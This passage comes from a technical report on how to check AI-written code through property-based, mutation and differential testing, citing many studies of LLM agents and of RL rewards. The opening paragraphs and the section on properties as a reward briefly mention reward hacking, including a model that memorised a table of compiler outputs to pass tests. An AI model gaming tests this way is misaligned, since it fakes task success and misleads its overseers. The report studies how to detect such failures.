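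The label fits the last case least well. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, and the compiler passed a collection of more than 900 C programs that developers use to test GCC. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from its failure to reject invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function with two parameters.

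Zhao and colleagues also count this as reward hacking, although nobody had optimised the compiler against SpecBench's visible tests. The compiler handled more than 97% of the held-out combinations in valid programs, but failed on a requirement that its developers' tests had never checked.

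## How does property-based testing widen what is checked?

The two hand-written tests for the sorting function miss `sort_c` because nobody thought to include a repeated number. In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, a statement that should hold for every permitted input, and a generator, a small program that produces random inputs, instead of choosing inputs one at a time. A testing tool then runs the function on many of these inputs and checks the property each time.

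Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced the method in 2000 with QuickCheck, a tool for the language Haskell. Hypothesis is the most popular tool for Python. A Hypothesis test of `sort_c` looks like this:

```python
from collections import Counter
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = sort_c(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
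    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

The `@given` line specifies the generator, which produces lists of integers. `Counter` records how often each number occurs, so the two assertions match the two clauses of the sorting specification. The test contains no expected outputs. This avoids much of the oracle problem, because a tester can check that a list is in order without knowing what the sorted list should be.

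Suppose the test fails on [7, −3, 12, 7, 0]. Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also makes the test fail, a step called shrinking. The test still fails without −3, 12 and 0, so Hypothesis drops them. The test passes if either 7 is removed, so Hypothesis keeps both. It then tries smaller numbers and ends with [0, 0], which makes it fairly obvious that the fault involves repeated values.

Dafny accepts a program only after proving these two clauses for every list, whereas Hypothesis checks them on perhaps a few hundred lists.

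### Kinds of property

| Kind | What must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Every output has some feature | Random samples from a Wald distribution are never negative |
| Round trip | Undoing an operation gives back the original | Splitting a dictionary into chunks and rejoining them gives the same dictionary |
| Metamorphic relation | The results of two or more runs are related in a known way | sin(π − x) = sin(x) |
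| Agreement with a simple model | The program behaves like a much simpler one | After any series of insertions and deletions, a database returns the same values as a Python dictionary |

The first two examples come from real bugs. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that found negative samples in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, and a function in a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service that kept returning the first chunk of a dictionary.

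Metamorphic relations are useful for the programs that Weyuker called non-testable, because nobody has to know the right answer to either run. They can also make a bug easier to trigger. For example, sorting `xs + xs`, a list followed by a copy of itself, should give a result twice as long as sorting `xs`. `sort_c` breaks this rule on every list except the empty one, even if the generator never produces a repeated number.

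### Which wrong programs a property accepts

Wrong programs can satisfy a property that every correct program satisfies, and there may be many of them. The table shows which of four properties each sorting candidate satisfies on every input. It includes `sort_e`, which returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a new candidate that returns a list of zeros the same length as its input.

| Property | A: returns its input | B: returns [] | C: drops duplicates | D: sorts | E: counts from 0 | Zeros |
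|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output in order | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In order, same length as the input | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| In order, same set of numbers as the input | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| In order, a rearrangement of the input | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Requiring the right length rules out B and C but accepts a list of zeros. Requiring the same set of numbers rules out the zeros but accepts C again, because a set ignores repeats. The prompt that Maaz and colleagues gave their agent lists `set(sort(x)) == set(x)` as an example of an invariant, which is true of sorting but misses the bug in `sort_c`.

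Combining the two is still not enough, because a function that turned [1, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 2] would keep the length, the set of numbers and the order. Only the last row is the full specification.

Few programs have a specification as short as this one, so testers usually check several partial properties and accept that some wrong programs satisfy them all.

### The inputs have to reach the bug

Even the full specification catches `sort_c` only if the generator produces a list with a repeated number. Suppose it draws three numbers independently from 1 to 1,000. The second differs from the first with probability 999/1,000, and the third differs from both with probability 998/1,000. The chance of a repeat is therefore

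1 − 0.999 × 0.998 ≈ 0.3%

Over 100 runs, the chance of at least one repeat is 1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰, or about 26%. A tester using this generator would therefore see `sort_c` pass about three times in four. Small changes to the generator make a large difference:

| Generator | Chance of a repeat in one run | Chance in 100 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% | about 1,000 |
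| 20 numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 17% | almost certain | 16 |
| 3 numbers from 1 to 10 | 28% | almost certain | 10 |

If the inputs are independent, the 3/n bound applies here too, but only to the failure rate on the generator's inputs.

A generator written in a natural way can also produce poor inputs. *Tuning Random Generators* (Tjoa, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a list generator that, at each step, stops or adds an element with equal probability. Half of its lists are empty and a quarter have one element, so at most the remaining quarter could reveal the bug in `sort_c`.

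The problem is worse when valid inputs have a complicated structure. Tjoa and colleagues tested a generator of small programs in a typed language. At first, 66% of its programs had type errors and another 25% had Boolean type. They wrote a system that calculates how the weights of the generator's random choices affect its output, then adjusts the weights so that inputs are more varied and more often valid. Afterwards, neither ill-typed programs nor programs of any single type made up more than 0.5% of the output. On standard benchmarks, generators tuned for variety and validity found bugs 3.1 to 7.4 times faster.

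### What property tests catch in real projects

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, studied 426 Python programs that use Hypothesis. For 40 of them, they measured how many mutants the existing tests detected. On average, each property test detected about 50 times as many mutants as each unit test, which checks the code on inputs a developer chose.

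*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports that the projects' tests detected 1,610 mutants. Unit tests caught 1,365 of them and property tests caught 467. Unit tests caught more in 32 of the 40 projects, and property tests in 6. Property tests could still catch more mutants per test if the projects had many more unit tests than property tests. The per-test comparison also favours property tests because each one runs the code on many inputs.

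These totals imply that the property tests caught about 245 mutants that the unit tests missed, which is a good reason to use both.

Ravi and Coblenz also varied the number of random inputs. The first 20 inputs found 76% of the mutants that property tests found at all, and Canedo reports 96% for the first 350. Once a property test has run a few hundred times, a better generator or another property will probably help more than further runs.

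Property tests that looked for exceptions, checked types or checked that a collection contained certain items were over 19 times as effective as the other kinds. Many mutants probably break a program badly enough to fail these simple checks. `sort_c` would pass them, though, because it raises no exception and returns a list containing only numbers from the input.

### Agents that look for bugs

Thinking of good properties takes time and knowledge of the code, and language models can do some of this work. Maaz and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used Claude Opus 4.1 as an agent for this. The agent read the code and documentation for each of 933 modules in 100 Python packages, proposed properties and tested them with Hypothesis. When a test failed, it assessed whether the code or the test was wrong before writing a bug report.

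The agent wrote 984 reports. The researchers had the same model score them all, then drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%. Two of the researchers judged 56% of the 50 to be valid bugs, with a 95% interval from 42% to 70%. They would have reported 32% of the 50 to the maintainers. Of the 21 reports with full marks under a later scoring scheme, 18 were valid.

The share of valid reports among all 984 may be below 56%, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth. The two judges also often disagreed before discussing the reports. Their initial agreement was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The maintainers' responses are firmer evidence but cover far fewer cases. The researchers reported five bugs, and maintainers merged patches for three.

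Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) went beyond Python libraries in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, running two such systems on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, 44 of which duplicated reports others had filed after the models' training data ended. Maintainers have confirmed 65 of the remaining 136 and fixed 23. Unconfirmed reports may still be valid, so these numbers do not give a false alarm rate.

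Specialised fuzzers, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs, reached more of the code in the compilers and in the PostgreSQL database than the better of the two systems did. Naziri and colleagues suggest using a fuzzer to supply the inputs and a language model to write the properties.

### When a model writes the wrong property

Some false alarms came from properties that the developers had never promised. Maaz and colleagues' agent expected a function that calculates the date of Easter to always return a Sunday. The function sometimes returns another day for the Julian calendar, and the maintainers explained that this was intended because the calendars differ. The agent also tested whether the class `LookupDict` behaved like a dictionary, as its name suggests, but the maintainer had already told another user that it wasn't meant to behave like one.

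A false alarm in a bug report wastes a maintainer's time, but in a test used to judge generated code, it means rejecting a correct program. If a model takes "sort" to include removing duplicates, as in the earlier example, the property it writes will accept `sort_c` and reject `sort_d` on any list with a repeated number. Improving the generator so that it produces more repeated numbers then makes the test reject `sort_d` more often. With three numbers from 1 to 1,000, a test of 100 runs would reject it about 26% of the time, and with numbers from 1 to 10, almost always.

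Early models struggled to write usable property tests. In *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023), Vikram and colleagues asked models to write them from the documentation of 40 Python functions. Maaz and colleagues note that, with the best model and prompt, only 41% of the tests ran without error and passed on the existing code. The tests covered at most 21% of the documented properties. Vikram and colleagues had a model write versions of each function that broke a particular property, and counted the property as covered if the test caught at least one.

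Current models do much better. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing ones that random inputs would rarely trigger. Agents had to find them by writing Hypothesis tests from the documentation. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4% of the bugs, the newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, and the weakest, Grok 4.1 Fast, found 42.1%.

The number of bugs found depended heavily on the prompt. When told only to write a test that fails, Opus 4.8 found 39.3% of the bugs, because it usually stopped after exposing one. When told to use Hypothesis and cover the whole documented specification, it found about 81%. Adding a list of property types to look for made almost no difference.

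Jing and colleagues examined a sample of the failures and traced most of them to the generator. In 31% of cases, the agent had told Hypothesis to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range did not include them. The equivalent mistake in the sorting test would be to add `assume(len(set(xs)) == len(xs))`, which discards every list with a repeated number. The two assertions would still be a full specification, but the test would never expose the bug in `sort_c`, however many times it ran.

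A property can also fail to catch a fault because it takes its expected value from the code under test. Canedo found this in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked that the width of a holding pattern, the oval that a waiting aircraft flies, was within 6% of twice the aircraft's turning radius. A mutant that lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots shrank the pattern by 24%, but the test still passed because it calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, at the same wrong speed.

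Across 366 mutants, the simulator's 12 sets of property tests caught only 3 that the hand-written tests had missed. Canedo then rewrote the holding-pattern test to use values from the published flight procedure, and it caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. These results come from one system and one researcher, but an agent that has just read the source code can easily make the same mistake of calling one of the program's own functions to compute the expected answer.

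### Properties as feedback

*PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses property violations to help a model correct its own programs. One copy of the model writes a program, and another derives properties from the problem description and generates test inputs. If the program violates a property, the second copy returns the shortest input that causes the failure. The first copy then revises the program, up to five times.

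Before using a property, the system checks it against the example tests that come with the problem and drops it if it fails on any of them. This removes many wrong properties but cannot remove weak ones, such as "the output is in order" for a sorting function, which holds for every valid test.

The first comparison was between two ways of describing the same failure to the model. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, 28.1% of programs were correct before any revision. After one revision, 32.0% were correct when the model was given the expected output, and 36.2% when it was given the property its program had broken.

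For the full system, the table gives the percentage of all LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| Model | No feedback | Best rival method | With properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 64.4 | 73.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.5 | 80.5 | 83.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 75.5 |

Other ways of revising code therefore achieved most of the improvement over no feedback, and properties added about 3 points more. This gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because properties did best for all six models on each of four sets of programming problems.

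Shrinking failing inputs seems to help language models as well as people. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, feedback with the shortest failing input raised the average score of three models by 13.2 points, compared with 9.1 points for the longest.

He et al. argue that a model can often check an answer it could not have produced. On 100 problems, DeepSeek-R1-32B was 63% accurate at writing programs and 87% accurate at verifying them. Verification accuracy rose to 93% after the example tests had filtered the checks. But in one analysis, 25.3% of the programs ran normally and gave a wrong answer, and the property checks exposed only about half of these. The rest (12.6% of all programs) satisfied every property on every input tried.

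### Properties as a reward

A trainer can also reward a model when its program satisfies the properties. If the generator draws new inputs each time, the model cannot earn this reward by storing the answers, the way Codex did with its table of compiler outputs.

For training, a weak generator is often less harmful than a weak property. With 100 runs, each on three numbers from 1 to 1,000, `sort_c` passes the full specification about 74% of the time and `sort_d` always passes. `sort_c` therefore receives less reward on average, so training should gradually favour `sort_d`. If the property checks only that the output is in order, both programs always receive the full reward and training favours neither. The full specification loses its advantage if the trainer reuses one saved set of generated inputs in every round, because `sort_c` would then pass either every time or never.

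Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, used properties as a reward where no tests existed. The task was to write code for 12 Python libraries that the model, Qwen3-32B, hardly knew. The main part of the reward depended on how far a program got:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses, but its imports fail | 0.1 |
| Stops with an error | 0.3 |
| Runs but returns nothing | 0.5 |
| Returns a value of the expected type | 0.7 |
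| Passes the property tests | 1.0 |

Software generated the property tests, mostly from the libraries' type annotations. The tests check, for example, that a result has the right type and shape and that repeated runs give the same result. They also include assertions from the libraries' source code.

Properties like these do little to test whether a function does what it is meant to do. For `sort_a`, they check that it returns a list of the right type and length, and that it gives the same result every time. A version that returned its input unchanged would probably earn the full reward, unless the source code happened to contain an assertion about order.

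To measure how often this kind of gap mattered, Kadam compared the outputs of 9,509 programs that passed the property tests with reference outputs. The outputs matched for 95.4% of programs on tasks that needed a single call to the library, 88.5% on tasks that combined a few calls, and 76.6% on tasks that needed full programs. Almost a quarter of the full programs therefore gave a different output from the reference, though some of those outputs may have been acceptable alternatives.

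A model trained with Kadam's method, which teaches it to combine reusable sequences of library calls, passed the property tests on 61.4% of tasks, compared with 52.7% after ordinary GRPO training. Both methods used the property tests in their reward, so the difference does not measure how much the properties contributed. On 132 separate tasks from the libraries' tutorials, the model trained with Kadam's method passed the property tests on 57.3% and matched the reference outputs on 51.8%.

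## How does mutation testing expose weak tests?

Mutation testing evaluates a program's tests rather than the program itself. A tool makes many altered copies of the program, called mutants, and runs the test suite on each. A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails and survives if every test passes. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed. Ravi and Coblenz, and later Canedo, judged property tests by how many mutants they detected.

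In the opening example, `sort_c` is a mutant of `sort_d` that survives both tests, whose inputs are [3, 1, 2] and []. A third test, which checks that [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 2, 2], kills it.

### Four mutants of an insertion sort

Tools usually make mutants from a fixed list of changes, called mutation operators. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, use six kinds, which include replacing `+` with `-`, `<` with `<=` and `and` with `or`, and altering constants. `sort_d` offers little to change because it calls a built-in function, so here is a program that does its own sorting:

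```python
def insertion_sort(xs: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    ys = []
    for x in xs:
        i = len(ys)
        while i > 0 and x < ys[i - 1]:
            i = i - 1
        ys.insert(i, x)
    return ys
```

It takes each number in turn and moves it left past every larger number already in place.

| Change | Tests on [3, 1, 2] and [] | With the test on [2, 2, 1] added |
|---|---|---|
| `x < ys[i - 1]` becomes `x > ys[i - 1]` | killed: returns [3, 2, 1] | killed |
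| `i > 0` becomes `i > 1` | killed: returns [3, 1, 2] | killed |
| `while` becomes `if` | survives | killed: returns [2, 1, 2] |
| `x < ys[i - 1]` becomes `x <= ys[i - 1]` | survives | survives |

The third test raises the mutation score from 2/4 to 3/4. With `if`, a number moves left by at most one place. That is enough to sort [3, 1, 2] but not [2, 2, 1], where the 1 has to pass two numbers.

A mutation score is useful for judging correctness only if the original program is correct. `sort_c` and `sort_d` are mutants of each other. If a tool started from `sort_c`, a test requiring that [2, 2, 1] gives [1, 2] would kill `sort_d` and raise the score. A high score therefore means the tests closely constrain what the program does, even if the program is wrong.

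### Equivalent mutants

The `<=` mutant moves each number past equal numbers as well as larger ones. Two 2s may swap places, but the resulting list is the same, so no test can kill this mutant, which is called an equivalent mutant. If the function sorted people by age, the same change would reverse the order of people with the same age. A test could then detect the change, and a specification might forbid it.

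No program can identify every equivalent mutant. The proof uses the function from the start of the report, which runs a program P on an input i and then sorts its own argument. Suppose a mutant also runs P on i but then returns an empty list. If P never stops on i, neither function returns, so they are equivalent; otherwise, a test on [1] tells them apart. A tool that identified every equivalent mutant would therefore solve the halting problem.

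Tools can still remove obvious equivalent mutants. Zhu and colleagues' tool, for example, checks that a changed constant differs from the original, but it would not recognise the `<=` mutant as equivalent. A score of 90% may therefore mean that the tests miss a tenth of the faults or that a tenth of the mutants are equivalent, and someone has to examine the surviving mutants to find out.

### From small faults to real bugs

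Mutants cover only a tiny part of the ways in which a program can be wrong. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Frederick Sayward, in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978), made two assumptions that explain why mutants may still be enough:

- Competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so a faulty program is usually close to a correct one.
- Tests that detect simple faults also detect more complex ones. This is the coupling effect.

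*Mutation Analysis* (2022) says the coupling effect holds with "high probability", and the insertion sort shows why it isn't certain. The test on [2, 2, 1] kills the `if` mutant and also exposes `sort_c`, which drops duplicates. A test on [3, 2, 1] also kills the `if` mutant, which returns [2, 1, 3]. If this test replaced the one on [2, 2, 1], the suite would still kill every mutant in the table that any test can kill, but `sort_c` would pass.

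Just, Jalali and colleagues examined the coupling effect on real bugs in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014). They used 357 bugs from five Java programs, each with the developers' fix and at least one test that exposes the bug. *Tailored Mutants Fit Bugs Better* (2016), which follows the same approach, counts a mutant as coupled to a bug if a test that exposes the bug kills it and the project's other tests do not. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) gives the classification that Just and colleagues supplied:

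| Relation to mutants | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coupled to mutants | 262 | 73% |
| Would need stronger versions of existing operators | 25 | 7% |
| Would need new operators | 7 | 2% |
| Not coupled to mutants | 63 | 18% |

For about three-quarters of the bugs, then, a surviving mutant could have led a developer to write the missing test.

Even the 73% may be too high, because the comparison uses only the tests that developers happened to write. Suppose the insertion sort had dropped duplicates, and its developers fixed the bug and added the test on [2, 2, 1]. Only the new test kills the `if` mutant, so the bug would count as coupled. But a tester who saw that mutant survive might just as easily have written the test on [3, 2, 1], which would miss the bug.

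Running a whole suite on every mutant is also slow. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) describes a system in real use that, for this reason, shows developers only one mutant per line. Developers who use it write stronger tests, both in response to the mutants and in anticipation of them. At Meta, Harman and colleagues (2025) have used language models to write tests aimed at particular mutants.

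### Wrong patches written to pass the tests

Language models can also write the mutants. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used this to produce the stronger tests that, as described earlier, rejected about a fifth of the accepted patches on SWE-bench Verified. Their system uses OpenAI's GPT-5 and works through each task as follows:

1. GPT-5 reads the bug report, the developers' fix and the existing tests, then writes more tests for unusual cases.
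2. It reviews the new tests for details that only the developers' fix would satisfy, such as the exact wording of an error message, and loosens them.
3. A tool finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. GPT-5 adds tests for any that no test has reached.
4. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the fix. Each should pass the original tests but be wrong in a way that matters to the bug report.
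5. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each mutant is relevant and whether it is equivalent to the fix.
6. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it and accepts the fix. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

These mutants look like the work of a careless developer. In one task, Astropy, an astronomy library, had to read commands in a data file, and the word "NO" that marks missing data, regardless of case. The developers' fix converts the word to capitals before comparing it. The mutant accepts only "NO" and "no". It passed the existing tests, which used only those two spellings, but it fails on "No".

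GPT-5's mutants do not always contain the error it describes. In one task from the plotting library Matplotlib, its code matched the developers' fix except for a missing comment. The judgements in step 5 are meant to catch such cases, and they matched human judgements of equivalence for 98 of 100 sampled mutants.

The table shows what each stage contributed, using patches from the 30 leading agents at the end of 2025. A task counts if the new tests rejected at least one patch that had passed:

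| Tests added | Tasks affected, of 500 | Average fall in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's first tests | 190 | 10.34 points |
| Also tests for unreached lines | 198 | 11.30 points |
| Also tests aimed at mutants | 251 | 14.56 points |

About 70% of the fall came from just asking a capable model for more tests. Tests aimed at mutants accounted for another 3.3 points, over three times as much as tests for unreached lines. A test can reach a line without checking its result, but a test aimed at a mutant has to tell a wrong result from the right one.

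The leading agent, TRAE, dropped from first place to fifth as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. All 30 agents changed rank. Harder tasks did not have better tests, since scores fell by an average of 16.5 points on 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

These results already account for the 53 tasks mentioned earlier, for which the researchers revised or removed new tests that could reject good patches. They found these tasks by inspecting the results for all 500 by hand. One fix in pytest, a testing tool, shortened a displayed value to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit even though the bug report doesn't mention it. The researchers call 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, a false-negative rate, but it is a share of tasks, not the false rejection rate r.

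Leaving out those 53 tasks gives a more cautious estimate. The tests then reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% instead of 19.8%, and the average fall is 11.2 points.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One Django task requires passing a database password in an environment variable, whose value must be text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five accepted patches omit the conversion and fail a new test that uses a number as the password. If a password can only be text, those patches are correct. The system uses the developers' fix to define correct behavior, so it cannot determine which inputs the specification permits.

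### Rewarding a model for killing mutants

Trainers can also use mutants to teach a model to write better tests. In MIST-RL, an 8-billion-parameter model writes tests one at a time. The model earns a reward for each test that kills mutants no earlier test has killed, and a penalty for each test that doesn't. The penalty grows as the suite gets longer.

On HumanEval+, the trained model killed 74.0% of mutants with an average of 6.1 tests, while CodeRM-8B, the model it started from, killed 45.5% with an average of 7.6. In one exercise, the program must decide whether rotating a list can sort it. One mutant skips the rotation that moves only the first number to the end. It survived CodeRM-8B's tests, which included [3, 4, 5, 1, 2], because sorting that list takes a different rotation. The trained model wrote a test on [2, 1], which killed the mutant because sorting that list requires the skipped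 rotation.

Both parts of the reward mattered. When the researchers stopped distinguishing new kills from repeated ones, the mutation score fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

The higher mutation score helped much less in choosing correct programs. Zhu and colleagues used each model's tests to pick one program out of ten for every HumanEval+ problem. The trained model's tests led to a correct choice on 80 of the 164 problems (48.8%), compared with 75 (45.7%) for CodeRM-8B's. With 20 programs to choose from, the difference was two problems.

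*Ockhamareto* (Huang, Harman and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write the whole suite at once. A single reward for the suite would not show which tests had earned it, so each test also gets credit for the mutants it is the first to kill. If three tests are the first to kill 40, 2 and 0 of 100 mutants, their scores are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, with a mean of 0.14. The method subtracts the mean from each score and halves the result, which raises the advantage of the most useful test by 0.13 and lowers the others' by 0.06 and 0.07.

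The model also earns a bonus for a concise test suite. A suite loses this bonus if another suite in its group is better with no more tests, or equally good with fewer.

On 2,126 Python functions, the model trained with Ockhamareto killed 49.9% of mutants with an average of 2.60 tests, while one trained with MIST-RL killed 31.3% with 4.67. Huang and colleagues reimplemented MIST-RL on their own 4-billion-parameter base model and counted only the first five tests of each suite. MIST-RL's full suites were longer, so they may have killed more than 31.3%. But Ockhamareto's first test alone killed 33.3%. Removing the credit for individual tests lowered Ockhamareto's score to 41.2%, and removing the bonus lowered it to 40.0%.

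The gain came with a lower pass rate on the correct program, which the mutation score does not show. On average, only 68.8% of the Ockhamareto model's tests passed, compared with 72.7% for MIST-RL and 77.1% for the version without credit for individual tests. Part of the shortfall comes from the suites that did not run at all, about 15% of the total, and the rest comes from tests that would reject correct code. The reward gives a weight of 0.8 to killing mutants and only 0.2 to passing on the correct program, which may explain why training did not remove these tests.

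### An agent that tests its own patches

Mutants may also help when a model makes the same mistake in its code and its tests. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, used mutants to train an agent to write better tests for its own patches. They trained the agent's 30-billion-parameter model on 230 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

For each task, the agent writes a patch and a test. The training software then makes variants of the patch, some with fixed operators and others with Claude Opus 4.8. It runs the benchmark's tests on every variant and keeps only the variants that fail. To these it adds failed patches from the agent's other attempts at the same task. The agent's test kills a variant only if an assertion fails, so a crash doesn't count.

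A correct patch earns 3 points. The test earns up to 1 point for the share of wrong patches it kills, and another 0.5 if it kills them all. It loses 0.5 if it accepts the agent's own patch when that patch is wrong, and 0.25 if it rejects a correct one. Smaller terms reward good working habits. The researchers chose the weights so that an attempt with a correct patch always scores higher than one with a wrong patch, even if the wrong patch comes with a better test.

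The table gives results on 270 other tasks from the benchmark:

| Training | Tasks solved at the first attempt | Accepted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward for correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full reward without mutants | 38.1% | 29.5% |

Removing the mutants lowered the result more than removing any other component the researchers tried. The drop was 4.9 points, or about 13 tasks. Without mutants, the result was also lower than with the reward for correct patches only, but by only four tasks.

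With the full reward, the false acceptance rate a of the agent's tests fell from 27.0% to 12.6%, and the false rejection rate r fell from 28% to 20%. Most accepted patches were still wrong because only about one candidate in ten was correct, by the formula given earlier. A patch counts as correct here if it passed the benchmark's own tests, which SWE-ABS found to be weak on many tasks.

Killing every mutant is also weaker evidence than it may seem. In one example, the agent's test killed all eight mutants of a Matplotlib patch. If those were a random sample, the calculation behind the 3/n bound would give 95% confidence only that the test misses less than about 31% of such mutants. The bound also assumes that the test was written before the sample was drawn, but the agent can revise its test up to three times when mutants survive.

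### Are models' mistakes like mutants?

The 1978 assumptions concern human programmers, and the evidence for code written by models is mixed. Mohsin and colleagues ran the trained agent's tests on wrong patches from four sources:

| Source of the wrong patches | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Mutation operators used in training | 91% |
| Other mutation operators | 84% |
| A model that wrote no mutants for training | 79% |
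| Genuine failed attempts by independent systems | 74% |

The coupling effect holds in part. Before reinforcement learning, the agent's tests rejected about 62% of the genuine failed attempts, so practice on mutants helped with real mistakes. But the tests still accepted 26% of those attempts, compared with 9% of the familiar mutants, so a mutation score would overstate how well they catch a model's real errors.

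The assumption that programs are nearly right is less well supported, at least if "nearly" means one small edit away. Yu and colleagues read 100 of the agents' patches that passed the original tests but failed the new ones. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, but found only one off-by-one error, the kind a simple mutation operator produces. In an incomplete fix to SymPy, an agent changed how one method created objects but left the same fault in several related methods. Changing a single symbol in the developers' fix would not reproduce that error.

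The categories are approximate. In later conference slides, Yu and colleagues give 46% and 29% for the two largest groups and report agreement between judges of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. The sample contains only patches that passed a project's tests, and those tests had probably already screened out many patches with simple mistakes. Patches written by people might look similar after the same filter.

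Mutants written by a model seem to resemble these mistakes more closely. When Mohsin and colleagues trained their agent with fixed operators alone, it solved 40.4% of tasks instead of 43.0%, and the share of accepted patches that were correct fell from 41.7% to 35.0%. Even a weaker model's mutants gave better results than the operators alone.

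## What does it show when two programs disagree?

A mutation tool compares a program with altered copies of itself. Differential testing instead compares it with a different program that should do the same job, running both on the same inputs and treating every difference in their results as a possible bug.

*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL tested C compilers this way, using randomly generated programs as Csmith's developers later did. Nobody had to work out what a program should print, so people spent time only on the few tests that produced a difference. Software shortened each of those tests before anyone examined it, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few.

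When two programs behave differently on the same input, the difference doesn't show which one is wrong, and both may be right. For example, two correct C compilers may make different choices where the C standard allows more than one.

What a tester can conclude depends on where the second program came from:

| Second program | If the outputs agree | If the outputs differ |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted reference | The new program is right on this input, provided the reference is | The new program is probably wrong, unless the specification allows both outputs or the reference has a bug |
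| An earlier version | The change did not affect this output, so any old bug remains | The change altered the output, perhaps on purpose |
| An independently written program | Both are right, or both make the same mistake | At least one is wrong, if the specification allows only one output |

EvalPlus relied on reference solutions, so its developers first had to repair the faulty ones. Developers in industry commonly compare a program with an earlier version of it. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing*, by Gulzar, Zhu and Han, describes this practice at Google.

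In the earlier example where `sort_c` replaces `sort_a`, the two versions give different outputs for [3, 1, 2], where the change fixed a bug, and for [1, 1, 2], where it introduced one. The comparison reports both differences in the same way, and only someone who knows the purpose of the change can tell which is the fix and which is the new bug.

### Comparing patches with the developers' fix

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) used differential testing to find wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted. They examined 877 accepted patches from three agents, CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands.

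Of these patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the projects' full test suites. They had passed the benchmark because it runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. Without these patches, the agents' scores fell by 4.5 points on average. One of the failing patches, to Django, encoded data in an old format that Django's existing decoder could no longer read.

To find differences that no existing test would reveal, the researchers built a tool called PatchDiff:

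1. It runs the project's tests with each patch and records which functions call which. From these records it picks target functions, which the tests call directly and which either contain a change or lead to one. Developers usually have definite expectations of such functions.
2. It keeps at most ten targets, preferring those with the fewest calls between them and the changed code.
3. For each target, it shows GPT-4o mini both patches, the relevant code and an example of how a test reaches the change. The model explains how the patches differ and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other. It makes ten attempts.
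4. If an attempt finds no difference and some of its tests fail with both patches, the model has two chances to repair them so that they pass with the developers' fix.
5. The tool discards tests that exercise anything besides the target function. It runs the rest 20 times with each patch and keeps a test only if it always passes with one and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%. Of these 260, 215 had passed all the project's own tests.

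One case concerns SymPy, the mathematics library. SymPy normally simplifies expressions as it creates them, but users can switch this off. A user who did so could not create the point (1, 2), because SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The error came from a safety check that computed the imaginary part of each coordinate and rejected the point if the result counted as true. With simplification off, the result always counted as true, even for real numbers.

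The developers changed the check to ask whether the imaginary part is definitely not zero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever simplification was off. With simplification off, the three versions behave like this:

| Point | Original code | Developers' fix | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | error | accepts | accepts |
| (i, 1), where i is the imaginary unit | error | error | accepts |

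The benchmark's tests covered the behaviour in the first row. PatchDiff generated a test for the behaviour in the second row, and this test shows that CodeStory's patch disabled the check without repairing it.

### From 22 wrong patches to six points

A different output can still be correct, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

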